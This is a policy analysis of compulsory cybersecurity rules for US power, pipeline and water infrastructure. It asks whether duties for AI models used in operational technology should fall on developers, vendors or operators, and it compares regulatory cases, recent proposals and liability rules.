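*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft-funded workshop report, describes how differences in resources between operators affect their ability to manage AI risks. A law requiring notice before updates would give even the smallest utility a contract term that only large customers can now demand. Joint purchasing could achieve some of this without a law, if enough utilities agreed on what to ask for.

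*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that because "only a handful of providers" build the large models on which other sectors depend, a weakness in one model can spread to everything built on it. A careful utility cannot protect other utilities from that. The argument therefore supports duties for suppliers more than extra duties for every utility. Its strength depends on how many operators share a model, which nobody has measured.

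### Objections and replies

Cost is the objection that has most often stopped cybersecurity rules for US water utilities. Small utilities have fewer customers to share the cost, as they do when buying new controllers. Willson (2026) writes in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* that small utilities make up most of the 150,000 US drinking water and wastewater providers, and that lawmakers have been reluctant to burden them for most of the past two decades.

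Exempting small utilities would solve the cost problem but leave out many of the recent victims. In the attacks that began in late July 2026, hackers shut down the control system of the water plant in Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people, and officials asked residents to conserve water for several hours. A better option is a very short list of compulsory standards for small utilities, such as bans on default passwords and on controllers that strangers can reach from the internet. A former CISA official told Willson that the attackers had exploited the lack of basic controls that experts had known about for decades. A technician could make both changes in days, and public money could pay for anything more expensive.

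Critics also warn that operators will focus on passing audits rather than preventing attacks. The pump predictor's vendor could hold every document a rule required and still ship a poisoned model. Inspectors can reduce this problem by testing security directly as well as reading paperwork. They could try the default password, look for the controller from outside the network and ask staff to run a station without SCADA for an hour. Such inspections need people who understand industrial equipment, and they are scarce. Paperwork can still help, because a utility that lists its equipment only to satisfy an auditor can use the list to check for affected devices when a flaw is discovered.

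AI changes faster than regulation. A detailed rule from 2023 about chatbots would probably have missed agents that log in to other systems and run commands. So legislators can put durable aims into law and leave technical details to guidance that the regulator can revise. An aim such as "test each new version before it can affect equipment" should make sense for any model. The drawback is that an operator may not know how much testing will satisfy the regulator.

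Another objection is that regimes overlap. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread across 22 agencies. A city that supplies both electricity and water may have to describe one attack on several forms while its staff are still trying to contain it. Regulators could agree on one form and accept each other's audits. The objection is much stronger against a separate AI regime with its own inspectors than against adding a few questions about AI to existing inspections.

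Compulsory standards can also delay AI that would make a plant safer. If a model that predicts pump failures would prevent two a year, four preventable failures would occur during a two-year approval process. The best way to limit such delays is to match the requirements to what the AI controls. A model that only advises staff could be used immediately if the vendor kept logs and gave notice of changes, while a model that starts and stops pumps would first have to pass tests at the plant. Vendors would have an incentive to describe a controlling model as advisory, so a regulator would need to check whether staff ever reject its recommendations.

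### The power grid

The longest-running compulsory cyber security rules in the US cover the high-voltage power grid. In August 2003 a blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress let federal regulators make grid reliability standards compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The commission approved the first full set of cyber standards, known as Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), in January 2008.

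CIP sorts the grid's control systems into high, medium and low impact, and sets the most duties for the first two. Companies must control who can enter the network and the building, train staff, prepare for recovery and check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install an applicable patch or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. The second option addresses a common worry about old equipment, because a company that cannot stop a turbine controller to patch it can comply by isolating it.

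A supply chain standard, CIP-013, has applied since October 2020. When a company buys equipment or services for its high- and medium-impact systems, it must have a plan that covers:

- how the vendor will report incidents and known vulnerabilities;
- how the two sides will coordinate their response;
- how the vendor will say when one of its employees should lose access;
- how the company will check that software is genuine and unaltered;
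- how both sides will control the vendor's remote access.

NERC has no authority over the vendors. The standard does not cover the final contract terms or the vendor's performance, so a company can comply by following its plan even if the vendor refuses to give notice of flaws. None of the five items covers training data or retraining. The main CIP definition covers only devices whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead would probably fall outside that definition, although a gateway inside the protected network would still have to meet many of the rules.

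The maximum legal penalty is more than $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 one company, which NERC did not name, agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations, or about $79,000 each. Fines this large give managers a reason to fund security, but also to spend heavily on documentation.

It is much harder to show that CIP has prevented attacks. No publicly confirmed cyber attack appears to have blacked out part of the US grid since 2008, but none had before then either. Local distribution networks, which are mostly outside CIP, have the same record. Grid companies also tend to be larger than water utilities, and the grid has spare capacity for reasons unrelated to cyber security. A useful study would compare similar companies just above and just below the thresholds for stricter duties, but outsiders would struggle to do this because regulators have kept the details of CIP violations confidential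 since 2020.

Experience with CIP gives some support to two of the objections. Controls on vendors' remote access to low-impact sites were approved in March 2023 but became compulsory only in April 2026. Many of the rules are also written for identifiable devices in known locations, so companies have found it hard to move covered systems to the cloud. An AI vendor that offers only a cloud service therefore faces an obstacle largely unrelated to how secure its service is. NERC began a project in 2023 to address the problem with cloud systems.

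### Pipelines after Colonial

Until 2021 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is also responsible for pipeline security, relied on voluntary guidelines and devoted few resources to the work. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that TSA's pipeline security branch had shrunk to a single full-time post in 2014.

On 7 May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware. They had entered through an old remote-access account that required only a password. The malware affected the company's office systems, and Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline carries close to half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The shutdown lasted about five days, and drivers emptied many petrol stations.

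TSA issued its first directive within three weeks. Operators of the most critical pipelines had to report incidents within 12 hours, name a security coordinator whom the government could reach at any time, and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines. A second directive in July 2021 ordered specific technical measures with short deadlines. Pipeline companies objected that some of these measures were suited to office computers and could disrupt OT. In July 2022, TSA replaced most of the detailed instructions with required outcomes. Companies had to separate IT from OT, control access, monitor their systems and patch them promptly according to risk. Each company now proposes a plan to achieve these outcomes, and TSA approves it.

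The directives show that a regulator with clear legal powers can act in weeks and fix a poor rule within a year. They also suggest that the complaint about rigid rules is a reason to draft rules better. But they are weak evidence that compulsion prevents attacks. There has been no publicly known repeat of the Colonial attack, but such attacks were rare before the directives too, and Colonial itself frightened pipeline companies into spending more. Compulsion could still plausibly help, because stricter control of remote access would have made the criminals' route much harder to use.

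TSA must regularly renew security directives of this kind. In November 2024 it proposed permanent rules for pipelines and railways, three and a half years after the attack that prompted the first directive.

### The water rule that did not survive

State inspectors visit most community water systems at least every three years to check wells, treatment equipment and records. On 3 March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states in a memorandum that these inspections must also cover the cyber security of any OT the utility uses. It argued that existing rules already required this, because inspectors had to assess equipment and controllers are equipment.

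Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in court, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new duty without the public consultation the law requires, and that state inspectors were not cybersecurity specialists. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. SEJ's *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* (2026) mentions the episode in connection with the attacks of summer 2026.

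The memorandum's withdrawal probably made no difference at Aliquippa, where attackers took over the controller using the default password one month later. The attack came only eight months after the memorandum was issued. With one inspection every 36 months, the chance that an inspector would have visited in that time was about 22 per cent. The case that the withdrawal mattered is stronger for the 2026 attacks. By late July of that year, more than three years after the memorandum, inspectors following the normal timetable would have visited most community systems once. It is unknown whether they would have noticed an exposed controller, or whether the utility would have fixed it.

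The court never decided whether the EPA's reading of the law was right, and nobody found out whether the inspections worked. The case mainly shows that a regulator needs clear authority from the legislature. Federal energy regulators received that authority in 2005, and TSA already had it in 2021.

A different water law suggests that compulsory standards may not be followed if nobody checks compliance. Since 2018, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people have had to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the EPA that they have done so. In May 2024, the EPA reported that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of that law. The agency may have chosen to inspect weaker systems, so the national rate could be lower.

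| Case | What the government could do | Best evidence of effect | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, since 2008 | Audit companies and impose large fines | Companies have changed their practices; no known blackout from a cyber attack | Larger companies, spare capacity, no such blackout before the rules |
| Pipelines, since 2021 | Issue directives quickly and approve each company's plan | No known repeat of Colonial | Such attacks were already rare; the attack itself changed behaviour |
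| Water inspections, 2023 | Very little once the court had suspended the memorandum | None, because the checks barely began | Does not apply |

In August 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act to give the EPA the authority it lacked. According to Willson, the EPA could order utilities to fix weaknesses it identified, and large utilities would have to undergo cyber security evaluations. The evaluations would not cover most of the towns that hackers attacked that summer, though an EPA order might. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for water, argued that utilities lacked the capacity to meet the threat and so needed more resources. The two positions are compatible, since a small utility would need money to obey an EPA order.

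Compulsory security standards in the US tend to follow a disaster in one sector. *OT Cyber Policy* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, argues that federal policymakers do not fully understand operational technology (OT) or how failures spread between systems. Sector-by-sector rules are badly suited to an AI model that electricity, water and hospital operators all use.

### The current US course

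President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 keeps AI developers outside any compulsory scheme. The National Security Agency leads classified tests of models' hacking ability and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Cooley's summary, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, explains that developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. An earlier draft of the order reportedly proposed 90 days, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

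The order rules out using its provisions to create a licence or approval requirement for new models. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents this as a way to avoid burdening innovators with unnecessary regulation. The administration requires its own agencies to follow CISA's directives but offers infrastructure operators help, including access to AI security tools for rural hospitals and local utilities.

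The order could help the water utility defend against attackers who use powerful models, but it does little to secure the models the utility buys. The classified tests measure how well a model can hack, so a small predictor trained on vibration readings would never qualify for them, even if its vendor had secured it badly.

Leading AI companies and the president signed a second voluntary scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. On the day of the summit, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had urged chief executives to monitor AI agents in critical infrastructure. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December,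 according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors are therefore due to be in place a month before the standards they might apply. Outside audits could still reveal a lot about how these companies protect model weights and supervise agents, especially if the results become public. The six signatories include makers of models and chips that many infrastructure vendors rely on, but the accord does not bind those vendors. The accord imposes no fine on a company that breaks its promise, though the company would face embarrassment and possibly an investigation for deceiving customers.

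In early October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed out that CISA, the agency with the closest links to infrastructure operators, has no visible role in the White House's AI task force. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' concern that the group could stumble in working with those operators. People who know models but not pumping stations may write sensible rules for protecting weights and overlook the gateway between the vendor and the PLC.

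CISA may still be consulted despite its absence from public discussions, and both the June order and Gold Eagle give it a role, but it may lack the capacity to fill it. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce under Trump. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Michael Daniel, a cyber security coordinator in the Obama White House, said that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to take part in planning for AI threats. TSA's one-person pipeline branch suggests that any plan for compulsory baselines that relies on CISA would first have to fund inspectors.

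### Two proposals and their authors' interests

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and the security industry. The recommendations cover stronger baseline security, AI-enabled defences for OT, and the ability to keep working during a disruption. They include stricter secure-by-design requirements, protection for equipment that operators cannot patch, and more money for operators with few resources.

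The coalition's founding members, which include Claroty, Nozomi Networks and Honeywell, sell OT security products or industrial equipment, and many of them would gain if governments required or paid for more protection. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Urgent Cyber Threat That Few in Washington Understand*, members disagree about how regulation should balance safety with flexibility, but share a concern about equipment that works only with the same manufacturer's products. That position also suits independent security companies. These interests are a reason to look most closely at recommendations that lead to purchases and to ask whether a cheaper measure would do. They do not make the advice wrong, and secure-by-design duties would impose costs on members that make equipment.

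In October the coalition had asked CISA to issue a binding directive on OT owned by federal agencies. Its main evidence, Greig reports, was a Government Accountability Office finding that only 7 of 22 agencies had fully met White House requirements to list their networked OT and similar devices. The lists were due in September 2024. Tatyana Bolton, the coalition's executive director, argued that guidance alone had not closed the gap. But the agencies had already missed a requirement, and most agencies also failed to fully meet the settings in CISA's compulsory cloud directive, so the finding is better evidence for enforcement than for another instruction. The coalition's proposal that each agency name one official responsible for OT may be its most useful part, since facilities staff often run the equipment while the IT department runs the network.

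ARI proposes that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. A federal agency would coordinate security for companies that develop models, make specialised chips, run AI data centres or deliver AI services. AI companies would also become subject to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Separately, ARI wants Congress to have CISA audit AI data centres and develop enforceable security standards with the industry. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) also points to the lack of a designation and a responsible agency, but focuses on data centres.

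ARI campaigns for stronger government oversight of AI, so the proposal fits its aims. AI companies could benefit too. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* explains that a designation gives access to federal services that are often free, including threat intelligence and help after an attack. In the article, Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicts that agencies would fight over which one should lead. Bob Kolasky, formerly of CISA, points out that the existing 16 sectors already work very differently. Both men now work for companies that serve government or infrastructure customers.

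Hayden also notes that a programme called ANCHOR-CI already lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The government could use it to bring in the largest model developers without first settling who should lead a new sector. ARI argues that AI needs a separate sector because it has risks other sectors lack, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights.

A designation would help most with attacks on large AI companies. It would help the water utility less, because it would not require vendors to test their updates, and standards for data centres would secure the building without stopping a poisoned model from running in it. Incident reports would be more useful to the utility. If a developer had to report that an attacker had altered its model, and the agency passed on the warning, the predictor's vendor could stop using that model before the next update.

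The Internet Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, prefers voluntary measures. It recommends that company boards demand evidence of security, that industries share registries of reliable agents and validated datasets, and that the government expand voluntary testing on the model of CyTRICS, a US Department of Energy programme that examines energy equipment for weaknesses. Published test results would give small buyers information they cannot obtain alone. Vendors with poor products could decline to take part, but they would lose sales if large customers refused untested products.

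### Where should the duty fall?

CISA and its partners wrote their 2025 principles for AI in operational technology for operators. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the principles leave open how organisations should evaluate vendors and divide liability. A compulsory baseline would have to settle both questions.

| Who has the duty | Example duties | What would change for the pump predictor | What would remain |
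|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Record data sources, sign model files, report compromises | The vendor could check where the model came from | The developer may not know how anyone uses the model |
| Vendor of the equipment or AI service | Test each version, give notice of updates, ship no default passwords, supply fixes for a set period | Every customer would get the same minimum without bargaining | Equipment already in use, and problems peculiar to one plant |
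| Operator | Isolate the gateway, check results on its own records, keep a manual fallback | A fault would do less damage, whatever its cause | The operator could not find a hidden backdoor or compel a vendor to answer |

Lawyers and economists often suggest placing a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. Suppose the predictor has 300 customers. The vendor could test an update on common types of controller once, for perhaps $20,000. If each customer had to run the same test for $500, the total cost would be $150,000, and many would skip it. By the same reasoning, a utility with uncommon pumps should check the predictions for those pumps, because only the utility has their records.

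CIP-013 requires grid companies to ask vendors for information that the vendors are free to withhold. Placing the legal duty on vendors instead would avoid this problem and help small utilities most. It would also raise prices somewhat and might drive out small vendors that cannot afford the tests, leaving more operators sharing the remaining suppliers.

Duties on developers would reach the most customers at once, but they are difficult to apply to free models. A research group that had to guarantee its published model for use in water treatment would probably stop publishing. A lighter duty to record data sources and report known compromises would preserve most of the benefit. Vendors that turn free models into commercial products could take on the remaining duties.

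Governments can also rely on liability, which makes a company pay after its product has caused harm. Cooley notes that the June order creates no new civil liability, so a US utility would depend mainly on its contract and ordinary state law. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. If the predictor costs $30,000 a year and a bad update contributes to a $3 million failure, the vendor would owe at most 1 per cent of the loss under such a cap.

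The EU has moved some of this risk to manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim without proving that the manufacturer was negligent, and the manufacturer stays responsible for defects in updates it controls. Only individuals can claim, so a utility could not use the directive to recover the cost of a ruined pump. A resident made ill by a defective model could claim, but would generally have to prove the defect and its link to the illness, which may be hard if the vendor has since retrained the model. Requiring vendors to keep old versions and test records would make such claims easier to decide and cost them little more than storage.
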